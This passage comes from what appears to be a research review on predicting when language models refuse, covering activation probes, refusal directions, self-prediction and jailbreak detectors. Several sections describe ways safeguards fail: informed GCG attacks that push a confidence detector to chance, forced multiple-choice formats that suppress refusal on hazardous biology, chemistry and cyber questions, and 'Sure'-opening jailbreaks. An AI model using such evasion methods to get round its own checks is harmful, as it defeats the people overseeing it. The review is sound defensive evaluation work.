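q = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + Σ w(i) · h(i)))).

Labelled examples determine the constant b and the weights w(i). Collu, Conte and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Before Decoding*, trained a probe at every block of three models, using 4,982 requests that a model should refuse and 5,000 harmless ones. They had a language model rewrite requests from each group in the style of the other, to make the groups harder to tell apart by style. They also kept similar prompts in the same split, so that the test set did not contain near-copies of training prompts.

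The best linear probes in the first half of each model were right 99.2% to 99.5% of the time. In Llama 3.2 3B, accuracy peaked at 99.3% at block 10 and was still 98.3% at the last block, block 28. The logits are computed directly from that block's output, so a classifier trained on the full output distribution could probably do nearly as well.

However, the labels describe the prompts, not whether each model refused them. Collu and colleagues removed harmful prompts that did not seem to cause refusals, but did not check which of the remaining prompts each tested model refused. One of the three models, Qwen3Guard, is a moderation model that normally outputs a safety label instead of a refusal. The probes were already right 88% to 89% of the time after the first block, when the model has done little processing, so much of their accuracy probably comes from the prompt's topic or vocabulary.

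*Deep Research Agents Brings Deeper Harm* (2025) trained a probe on whether a model actually refused, using 5,234 responses to jailbreaks, ordinary chat and harmless requests that models tend to refuse. Of these responses, 52% were refusals. The probe used the last layer's activations at the token that ends the model's thinking, and it was right 89.2% of the time. This is lower than the figure from Collu and colleagues, as one would expect when harm and refusal no longer coincide, though the models and prompts also differ.

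A simpler predictor is the refusal direction, which is the average activations on prompts the model refuses minus the average on prompts it answers. A new prompt's score is how far its activations point in that direction. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* tests such a score on 70 harmful prompts, with every response made to begin "I understand you're asking". The model went on to refuse 41 of them and comply with 29. Because all 70 prompts were harmful, a detector of harmful prompts would not have separated the two groups.

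At layer 12, the direction predicted refusal with an AUC of 0.65. The best of 116 combinations of layer and position reached 0.73, and a probe with a separate weight for each activation reached 0.85. The higher figures are probably somewhat inflated because there were so few prompts. Still, the gap between 0.73 and 0.85 suggests that one direction captures only part of the information about refusal in the activations. Joad and colleagues likewise found that refusal has some components common to many kinds of request and others specific to one kind.

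Probes can be very accurate at detecting jailbreaks. *Real-Time Jailbreak Detection via Safety-Weighted Semantic Entropy Probes* (Yigit, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.989 on Llama 3.2 3B. But *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024) found that probes for predicting whether a jailbreak will succeed often fail on attack methods missing from their training data. This is also the main weakness of Single Pass Detection.

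### Predicting only when the probe is confident

Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, designed a probe that makes a prediction when it is confident and otherwise lets the model respond. For refusals, the method works as follows:

1. Let Llama 3.1 8B respond to a set of prompts, and record which ones it refuses.
2. Train a linear probe to predict these outcomes from the activations of the prompt's last token at layer 18 of 32.
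3. On a separate validation set, find the lowest confidence threshold at which at least 90% of the predictions above it are right.
4. For a new prompt, use the probe's prediction if its confidence reaches the threshold. If it doesn't, generate the response.

Suppose the validation set has 1,000 prompts. At a threshold of 0.80, the probe makes 700 predictions and 616 are right (88%), which is not enough. At 0.85, it makes 600 predictions and 543 are right (90.5%). The threshold would therefore be about 0.85, and the model would have to respond to the other 400 prompts.

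The method borrows from conformal prediction, which can guarantee a maximum error rate. The standard version gives each of n validation prompts a score of 1 minus the probability the probe assigned to the correct label. It sorts the scores from lowest to highest and uses the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold, where α is the acceptable error rate. With 999 prompts and α = 0.1, that is the 900th score. The forecast for a new prompt is the set of all labels that score no higher than the threshold. If the new prompts come from the same source as the validation prompts, this set includes the correct label at least 90% of the time.

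The standard guarantee is an average over all prompts, including those where the set contains both labels or neither, so it doesn't strictly apply to the confident predictions alone, although Ashok and May present them as having it. Step 3 also doesn't correct for chance variation in the validation set. In another of their tests, which involved predicting whether the model would produce valid JSON, the accuracy of confident predictions fell as low as 84% on one dataset.

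On refusals, the confident predictions were right more than 90% of the time, but how often the probe was confident varied widely:

| Dataset | What the model was told to refuse | Share of prompts with a confident prediction |
|---|---|---|
| KnownUnknown | questions that have no answer | 15% |
| SelfAware | questions that have no answer | 44% |
| WildJailbreak | malicious requests | 83% |

The two lower figures may be more impressive. On those datasets, the model reasoned about the question before it answered or declined, so its first word would probably have given little indication of which it would do. On WildJailbreak, the model was instructed to refuse malicious requests, so the labels are closely tied to harm, and a harm detector might have done as well. Ashok and May did not test output probabilities on any of the three datasets.

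*Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* reports that probes were less accurate on longer responses. Among Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, they were more accurate on the larger models. The probes often needed fewer than 1,000 training examples. A later version of the paper reports that a warning system built on the probes reduced jailbreaking by 91%, but that result concerns unsafe answers, not refusals.

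### How much the wording of the question explains

A probe may just pick up features of the prompt that a much simpler program could find. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) tested this with 784 factual questions, many about events after the models' training data ended. A model that doesn't know the answer can say so, which counts as a refusal here, or give a wrong answer. Kazei trained probes to predict which it would do, and compared them with four classifiers that used only the question's words or features such as its length, subject, year and expected difficulty.

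The probes beat the best of these classifiers by 7.4 percentage points on Qwen3 1.7B and 16.3 points on Gemma 2 2B, but by only 2.2 points on Llama 3.2 3B, which is within the variation between parts of the test. The activations of at least two models therefore contained information about refusal that the classifiers could not get from the question. The comparison slightly favours the probe, because Kazei chose the best of 29 layers for it but the best of only four text classifiers.

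On Qwen3 1.7B, the probe was most accurate at the last layer, with an AUC of 0.944. The first output distribution comes directly from that layer, so a classifier trained on that distribution might have done about as well, but Kazei did not train one. Average confidence over the whole response was not enough to separate the two outcomes, because Qwen wrote both refusals and many wrong answers with high confidence.

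Kazei also made Qwen start with a refusal opening, usually one beginning with "As", on questions it had answered wrongly. Only about a third of these responses became full refusals, and the rest went back to answering. Openings that a model chooses itself probably predict refusal more reliably.

The text of the response is another simple baseline. Temporal Logit Observability reports that keywords in the response did about as well as the margin measured before generation.

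### Entropy at different depths

If the last layers remove information about refusal, a statistic computed earlier in the model should work better than the same statistic at the output. *What Intermediate Layers Know* tests this by using entropy to detect harmful prompts. It uses the logit lens, which applies the output layer to an earlier layer's activations to get a next-token distribution at that depth. It measures the entropy of this distribution at every token of the prompt, not only the last one.

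The study's best statistic on Llama and Qwen, monotonicity, is the share of steps from one token to the next at which entropy moves in the direction typical of harmful prompts. That direction is down for Llama and Qwen and up for Gemma. The table compares monotonicity with plain average entropy, giving the mean AUC over six pairs of harmful and harmless datasets:

| Statistic | Llama 3.1 8B, layer 22 | Llama 3.1 8B, last layer | Qwen3 8B, layer 25 | Qwen3 8B, last layer |
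|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | 0.941 | 0.865 | 0.941 | 0.929 |
| Average entropy | 0.663 | 0.912 | 0.861 | 0.919 |

The study concludes that the signal is strongest in the middle layers and degrades at the output. This is true of monotonicity, but on these two models average entropy improves towards the output, where it is almost as good as the best mid-layer result. On Gemma 7B, monotonicity was weaker, with an AUC of 0.759 at layer 19, and average entropy was weaker still.

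These results are not direct evidence about refusal, because the labels come from the source of each prompt and the versions of Llama and Gemma tested had not been through the chat training that teaches models to refuse. When the harmless prompts resembled harmful ones, the AUC of monotonicity fell to between 0.35 and 0.44, which means that monotonicity tended to rank the harmless prompts as more harmful than the harmful ones.

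### When the answer has to be a letter

The required format can change a refusal into an answer. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B 3,668 questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. One version let the models answer in their own words, while the other gave them four options and told them to output only the letter of the correct one.

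Llama refused about 10% of the time in the open-ended version but almost never in the multiple-choice version. On questions it usually refused in the open-ended version, it chose a letter and was right about as often as on other questions. The instruction to give only a letter caused most of the change. On 154 questions that Llama usually refused, this instruction cut the probability of "I", the usual first word of Llama's refusals, from about 0.5 to 0.05. Telling the model only that the question was multiple-choice left that probability between 0.34 and 0.52.

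To see how this happens, Epifantsev and colleagues used a version of the logit lens with a trained correction for each layer. In the open-ended version, the probability of "I" rose gradually from about layer 11. In the multiple-choice version, the probability of the correct letter jumped between layers 15 and 18, and "I" stayed near zero throughout. When they disabled the ten components that contributed most to the letters, the probability of "I" rose from less than 0.01 to about 0.05. Disabling random components in the same layers had little effect. The result did not hold for Qwen.

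The low refusal mass is accurate here, because the model does answer the multiple-choice version. It would be a mistake to use that score to predict what happens when a user asks the same question openly. Using activations would not have prevented this mistake. At layer 11, the similarity between Llama's activations and the refusal direction was 0.11 to 0.12 for the open-ended questions it usually refused, but less than 0.04 for the same questions in multiple-choice form, close to the 0.03 for harmless prompts. A required JSON format is different, because it only delays the refusal.

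The open-ended responses also provide a large check of how well opening words indicate refusal:

| Model and opening | Share of refusals with this opening | Share of other responses with it | Responses with this opening that were refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, "I" | 99.5% | 1.7% | about 87% |
| Qwen3 8B, "I" or "As" | 94.4% | 0.8% | about 60% |

The last column can be calculated from the other two and the number of refusals, which was 3,713 for Llama and 375 for Qwen. The results are strong for such short word lists, but they concern the words the models wrote, not the probabilities of those words. They may also be too favourable, because the labels came from matching phrases such as "I cannot", which misses refusals that are phrased differently.

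### Asking the model whether it will refuse

Self-prediction works without access to activations or probabilities. Gondil asked each model whether it would refuse a request and how confident it was, from 1 to 5, then made the same request in a new conversation. There were 300 base requests, each worded three ways. They covered ten topics, such as weapons and fraud, and five levels of harm, from clearly safe questions to requests from AdvBench.

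The table shows how often the forecasts were right, first on all requests and then on the ones that a model refused in only some wordings:

| Model | All requests | Refused about a third of the time | Refused about two thirds of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7% | 77.8% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 66.0% | 69.1% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0% | 55.6% | 66.7% |

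When a model refuses a request in one wording out of three, predicting "no refusal" every time is right 67% of the time. On the borderline requests, the Claude models did somewhat better than this, while GPT-5.2 and Llama did about the same. Each model had only 18 to 75 borderline requests in total.

Easy requests also raise the overall figures a lot. Gondil labelled level 3 borderline, but the refusal rate there was only 0.3%. At level 4, "likely harmful", it was 57%, and Claude Sonnet 4 made the most errors there (20.7%, compared with 9.0% at level 3). If those refusal rates apply to Sonnet 4, and it answered everything below level 3 and refused everything at level 5, a rule that predicts refusal only at levels 4 and 5 would be right about 93% of the time, as often as Sonnet 4's own forecasts.

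Stated confidence helped identify correct forecasts for some models. Sonnet 4.5 gave its highest confidence to 85% of its forecasts, and 98.3% of those were right. Llama's most confident forecasts were right only 76.3% of the time, and GPT-5.2 gave its highest confidence to 80% of the forecasts it got wrong.

A correct forecast doesn't show that a model has special knowledge of itself. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) tested self-descriptions of many kinds of behaviour and found that other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better than its own answers did (+0.35 against +0.24). A developer may not care where an accurate forecast comes from, but the result suggests asking a second, cheaper model for the same forecast as a baseline, which Gondil did not do.

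Refusal may also be an unusually easy behaviour to predict, because the first few words of a response often determine whether it is a refusal. In *Looking Inward* (2024), most models did no better than guessing the most common value when predicting properties that depend on much of the response, such as its length or the name of a story's main character. Partial refusals and safe completions may be similarly hard to predict.

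### Comparisons on the same data

None of these studies tests output probabilities against a probe, self-prediction or the wording of the prompt on refusals labelled from full responses. Setting the 95.7% of Sonnet 4.5 beside the 89.2% of a probe on another model would say little, because the prompts, models and refusal rates all differ. The last column of this table therefore includes only comparisons that used the same data:

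| Predictor | Cost per prompt | Access needed | Use on another model | Accuracy on the same data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output probabilities, first token | one round of computation | token probabilities | check the word list or retrain the classifier | no comparison with the next three rows for refusal |
| Activation probe | one round or less | activations | train a new probe | for refusal, 2.2 to 16.3 points better than the prompt's text (Kazei); for unsafe answers, worse than output distributions (Huang and colleagues) |
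| Self-prediction | one short extra response | ordinary chat | no training, but accuracy ranged from 80.0% to 95.7% (Gondil) | none with other predictors |
| Text of the prompt | a small classifier, without running the model | none | collect new refusal labels | for refusal, 2.2 to 16.3 points worse than probes (Kazei) |
| Full greedy response | up to hundreds of rounds | ordinary chat | nothing to retrain | the standard for greedy refusals; matching the opening tokens missed 2.5% to 20.3% of them (Howard and colleagues) |

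The comparison by Huang and colleagues comes from ProbGuard, and the way they fed activations into the predictor may explain part of the difference. Park and colleagues made another direct comparison in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*. The patterns in their logit scores matched those of refusal-direction probes under most conditions, with one model as an exception. This agreement doesn't show which signal better predicts refusal.

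Probes need very little computation beyond what the model already does to process the prompt, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) uses them alongside separate classifiers to detect misuse with less computation. Getting the activations is harder, because companies that offer models through an interface rarely expose them. Collu and colleagues note that a probe also has to be trained for each model, although Tsatsos found that probes for harm can transfer from a base model to a distilled one.

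The missing comparison would take little compute with an open model. One run per prompt provides both the activations and the first output distribution. Researchers could train one classifier on each, and a third on the prompt's text, using the same labelled responses for all three.

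## Manipulation by attackers and practical use

Most tests so far didn't involve anyone trying to mislead the predictor. Many jailbreaks work by changing the first few words of a model's response, because a model tends to continue a harmful answer once it has started. Scores from the first output distribution are vulnerable to these attacks because they depend on the same part of the response.

A jailbreak that makes the model begin with "Sure" and then answer lowers refusal mass to nearly zero. This correctly predicts that the model won't refuse, but it doesn't show that the prompt is harmless. To make the prediction wrong, an attacker would need to get a response whose opening doesn't match the rest, such as an apology followed by the full answer.

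Detectors that look for low confidence can also fail against attacks not designed to evade them, as happened with AutoDAN prompts on Vicuna 13B.

### Attackers who know the detector

Chen and colleagues tested Free Jailbreak Detection (FJD), which flags prompts with low first-token confidence, against an attacker who knows both the model and the detector. They adapted GCG, the attack that appends apparent gibberish, to evade FJD as well as jailbreak the model. The table compares this informed attack with ordinary ones on Vicuna 7B:

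| Attack | AUC of FJD |
|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 0.796 |
| Cipher | 0.863 |
| Hand-crafted, two groups | 0.805 and 0.794 |
| Informed attack, developed on Vicuna 7B | 0.476 |
| Informed attack, developed on Llama 2 | 0.902 |
| Informed attack, developed on Guanaco | 0.889 |

An attacker with full knowledge made FJD perform slightly worse than guessing. When the attacker had to develop the prompts on a different model, FJD detected them more easily than ordinary attacks, possibly because the transferred prompts had lost much of their effect on Vicuna. The results include only the AUC, so it is unclear how many transferred prompts still produced a harmful answer.

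Detectors that use internal signals can fail in the same way. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents an informed attack against each of four earlier detectors and against its own, MTK. It sets each detector's threshold to flag 5% of a sample of ordinary benign prompts.

| Detector | What it measures | Attacks caught, Llama 2 7B | Attacks caught, Vicuna 7B | Attacks that succeeded undetected, Llama 2 / Vicuna |
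|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | similarity of activations to a refusal direction | 4% | 0% | 78% / 90% |
| SaP | whether one layer's activations lie in a learned safe region | 0% | 0% | 62% / 92% |
| HSF | last-layer activations of the final tokens | 28% | 0% | 48% / 90% |
| GradSafe | gradients for the prompt paired with a compliant response | 12% | 0% | 50% / 81% |
| MTK | how the prompt's nearest neighbours change from layer to layer | 76% | 85% | 17% / 13% |

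None of these detectors uses the first output distribution directly. HSF comes closest because it reads the last layer's activations, from which the model computes its logits. A classifier trained on the whole first distribution may therefore be just as easy to evade, but this study did not test one. Park and colleagues, who track the margin between compliance and refusal tokens, exclude deliberate manipulation of the logits from their threat model.

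The four detectors may not be representative. In their overview of existing methods, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues list three others (GradCuff, SmoothLLM and JailGuard) as robust to informed attacks, but they did not test these.

MTK resisted attack much better. At every layer, it ranks 1,600 example prompts by how close their activations are to those of the new prompt, and records how high the nearest benign examples rank. An anomaly detector trained only on benign prompts then flags unusual sequences of ranks. An attacker can't optimise against ranks directly and has to use an approximation. Across 27 versions of the attack on Llama 2, at most 19% of attempts both succeeded and escaped detection. But the same people designed MTK and these attacks, and someone else might find a better approximation.

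MTK is a form of out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, where evasion is a known problem. Small deliberate changes to an unfamiliar image can make a detector score it as familiar. ODIN uses the same sensitivity to improve detection, by changing each pixel slightly. With text, an attacker can also make the prompt less unusual. Chen and colleagues suggest that jailbreaks may be unfamiliar to a model partly because of special characters and disguised meanings. A fluent jailbreak has fewer of these features, and on Vicuna 13B, FJD did worst on the readable prompts from AdvPrompter.

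### Harmless prompts that look harmful

A detector can also wrongly flag harmless requests, such as a shopkeeper's question about common shoplifting methods. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues measured this with similar requests from OR-Bench. They then added such prompts to each detector's training data, labelled as benign, and repeated the test. The jailbreaks in both tests came from GCG.

| Detector | Jailbreaks caught | Ordinary prompts flagged | OR-Bench prompts flagged | Jailbreaks caught, after retraining | OR-Bench prompts flagged, after retraining |
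|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradCuff | 90% | 5% | 12% | 85% | 8% |
| GradSafe | 71% | 4% | 9% | 67% | 8% |
| HSF | 38% | 5% | 32% | 23% | 27% |
| HiddenDetect | 83% | 5% | 6% | 80% | 4% |
| SaP | 73% | 4% | 3% | 41% | 1% |
| SelfDefend | 99% | 4% | 55% | 99% | 26% |
| SmoothLLM | 95% | 6% | 4% | 81% | 2% |
| MTK | 95% | 5% | 2% | – | – |

Four of the seven earlier detectors flagged more than twice as many OR-Bench prompts as ordinary ones. SelfDefend, which has a second language model judge the prompt, caught the most jailbreaks but flagged more than half of the harmless requests. Retraining reduced these false alarms for every detector, but all except SelfDefend then caught fewer jailbreaks. MTK's 2% is probably lower than it should be, because its benign examples included 200 prompts from OR-Bench, the collection used in the test.

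These detectors don't use the first output distribution either, but SelfGrader, which works from output probabilities, had a similar problem with OR-Bench prompts.

Some of these flags would be correct as predictions of refusal. Models often refuse questions like the shopkeeper's, and a score that forecasts the refusal is accurate even though the request is harmless.

### Secrecy and layered checks

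Chen and colleagues reply that operators can hide the detector from attackers, and that in practice attackers more often reuse prompts developed on other models. They report AUCs of 0.902 and 0.889 for such transferred attacks, which supports their reply, but a detector with an AUC near 0.9 can still make many errors. For example, FJD had an AUC of 0.895 for AutoDAN on Guanaco 7B, where it caught 82% of the jailbreaks but also flagged 19% of the benign prompts.

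The detector is also hard to keep secret. Chen and colleagues have published FJD's code, so an operator can hide only the settings and whether FJD is in use. An attacker who can send many prompts to a service also learns which ones it blocks, without knowing how the detector works. The transfer test doesn't cover an attacker who learns from blocked prompts.

A second defence is to add more checks. Suppose a confidence check catches 82% of attacks and flags 19% of benign prompts, while a separate classifier catches 90% and flags 2%. If the service blocks whatever either check flags, and their errors are independent, then

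attacks missed = 0.18 × 0.10 = 1.8%,

benign prompts blocked = 1 − 0.81 × 0.98 = 20.6%.

If an attacker learns to evade the confidence check completely, the share of missed attacks rises to 10%, but the service still blocks 20.6% of benign prompts. Layering the checks helps in this example, but the weaker check accounts for most of the benign prompts blocked. The errors may also overlap, since a disguise that gets past one check can get past another. An operator therefore needs to measure how often both checks miss the same attack.

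Published results are a poor guide to which checks to combine, because they can vary widely between studies and models. For AutoDAN prompts on Vicuna 7B, GradSafe had an AUC of 0.789 in tests by Chen and colleagues but 0.497 in tests by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, perhaps because the benign prompts or model versions differed. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also found that HSF's AUC for an attack called SAA was 0.976 on Vicuna 7B but 0.002 on Llama 3 8B, where its ranking was almost perfectly reversed.

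### Which log-probabilities companies provide

Anyone who runs an open model can read all its logits. Companies that offer models through an API have returned at most a short list of log-probabilities per token, and by late 2026 many of their newer models return none.

At OpenAI, access to log-probabilities depends on whether the model reasons before it answers. *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for them unless the reasoning effort is set to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna allow that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not. The *Changelog* also states that GPT-6 Astra doesn't support log-probabilities, but its November entry for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol doesn't mention them.

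Older OpenAI models without reasoning give more access to log-probabilities. In *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user confirms that a request for the 20 most probable tokens works on GPT-4.1 nano. In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer reports that both models return log-probabilities with reasoning turned off, but an empty list if the response must also follow a JSON format.

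Google offered log-probabilities for its Gemini models but has since withdrawn them from newer ones. In July 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced that the Gemini interface on Google's Vertex AI platform would return them for the chosen token and its top alternatives. J_Kvt later asked on Google's developer forum why they were missing (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*), and the reply was that this is intended and 3.X models no longer return them. J_Kvt could still get them from Gemini 2.5 Flash, but a user in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* writes that they had stopped working on 2.5 too.

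Anthropic lets developers call its Claude models with software written for OpenAI's interface. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, this route ignores requests for log-probabilities and always leaves that part of the response empty. It doesn't return an error, so a program that expects log-probabilities may run without receiving any.

| Models | Log-probabilities in late 2026 |
|---|---|
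| Open models run by the developer | all tokens |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 20 most probable tokens |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | only with reasoning turned off |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | none |
| Gemini 2.5 | users' reports conflict |
| Gemini 3.X | none |
| Claude, through the OpenAI-compatible interface | none |

Turning reasoning off to get the probabilities brings back the problem of the empty thinking block, so the forecast may not match how the model behaves in normal use.

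A short list also isn't enough to compute the margin that Park and colleagues use, unless the developer can query chosen tokens, for example by adding a bias to their logits. Anthropic's compatible interface ignores that bias setting as well.

When output probabilities aren't available, a developer can still estimate how often a model refuses by counting refusals in repeated samples. Anthropic's compatible interface rejects any temperature below 1 for Claude 4.7 and later models, so the count can't show what greedy decoding would produce. The interface also requires a separate request for each sample.

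### Refusals from separate classifiers

Even with full access to the model's probabilities, a forecast misses refusals that the model doesn't write. A classifier that checks prompts may block a request before the model computes anything, so there is no output distribution to use. A classifier that checks responses may block an answer after the model has started writing it. The first output distribution then correctly indicates an answer, but the user sees a refusal.

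OpenAI says it uses another kind of check for GPT-6 Astra, a separate system that looks for signs of misalignment while the model works as an agent and can stop a conversation for review. The system runs alongside the model, so it may intervene long after the first token.

Such refusals can be common, as they were for Anthropic's Opus 5. A developer who wants to predict what users see therefore needs two forecasts, one for the model and one for the classifiers around it. The classifier forecast has to be based on the text of the request or on records of earlier blocks. Logs should also record the two kinds of refusal separately. Otherwise, a developer might recalibrate refusal mass to fit blocks that don't depend on the model's probabilities.

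### How much error each use can tolerate

Researchers who want a measure that takes little compute can tolerate errors on individual prompts if the average moves in the right direction. The evidence supports using such a measure on open models whose refusals open predictably. In the fine-tuning experiment by Habibi and colleagues, the average probability of "I can't" on harmful prompts changed in the same direction as refusals, but by a larger amount. This is good enough for choosing which of many experiments to examine further, as Arditi and colleagues did, but the final results should come from full responses.

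Stopping a predictable refusal early requires much greater accuracy, because a false alarm deprives someone of a useful answer, while a missed refusal wastes only a few tokens. Suppose a model receives 100,000 prompts and refuses 2% of them. The forecast by Howard and colleagues missed at least 2.5% of refusals and misclassified up to 1.9% of non-refusals as refusals. At those rates, it would correctly stop 1,950 refusals and wrongly stop 1,862 answers.

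The false positive rate would have to be about 0.02% to lose only one answer for every 100 refusals stopped. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is this low would take about 15,000 answered prompts with no false positives, but Howard and colleagues gave each model only 2,650 prompts in total.

The savings from stopping refusals early are also small. OpenAI charges $10 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Sol, so a 100-token refusal costs a tenth of a cent. If the model refuses 2% of a million prompts, stopping every refusal at the first token would save about $20. Savings matter more for long refusals or for a company running its own models, but reported accuracy isn't yet good enough to stop responses automatically.

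For measuring over-refusal, the tolerable error depends on how common it is. If r is the true refusal rate on harmless prompts, t the true positive rate and f the false positive rate, then

measured rate = t · r + f · (1 − r).

With t = 0.975 and f = 0.019, a true rate of 15% appears as 16.2%, which is accurate enough to detect a large improvement. A true rate of 2% appears as 3.8%, nearly twice as high. With a labelled sample, a developer can estimate t and f and correct the result:

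r = (measured rate − f) / (t − f).

The sample has to consist of harmless prompts, because Qwen2.5 7B used its uniform refusal wording mainly for plainly harmful requests, and measuring t on those requests would give too high a value. Over-refusal tests often use only a few thousand prompts, so generating and labelling the full responses is usually practical. Refusal mass is more useful during training, as an early warning of over-refusal.

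A first filter that passes suspicious prompts to a stronger check can tolerate many false alarms, because the second check can clear them. It can't tolerate many misses, because the stronger check never sees those prompts. For AutoDAN, across the six models that Chen and colleagues tested, FJD caught between 68% and 96% of the jailbreaks and flagged between 10% and 44% of the benign prompts. On Vicuna 7B, where it caught 68% and flagged 23%, adding a stronger check that catches 90% and flags 2% would give

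attacks caught = 0.68 × 0.90 = 61%,

benign prompts blocked = 0.23 × 0.02 = 0.5%.

Running the stronger check only on flagged prompts spares most benign prompts from it, but catches far fewer attacks than running it on every prompt. Single Pass Detection would make a better filter on Llama 2 7B, but only against known kinds of attack, and an informed attacker may be able to evade it. Output probabilities are therefore adequate as a filter only against familiar attacks on a model the operator has tested. Sending a random share of the unflagged prompts to the stronger check would help the operator notice when the filter has stopped working.

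A defence used on its own must catch nearly every attack, including those designed to evade it, while flagging no more than perhaps one benign prompt in a thousand. None of the reported results for output probabilities meets that standard. FJD flagged at least 10% of benign prompts in the AutoDAN tests and did no better than chance against an informed attacker. Even MTK, which did best against informed attacks, let 13% of attempts on Vicuna 7B succeed undetected. If each attempt had an independent 13% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would succeed at least once about 75% of the time.
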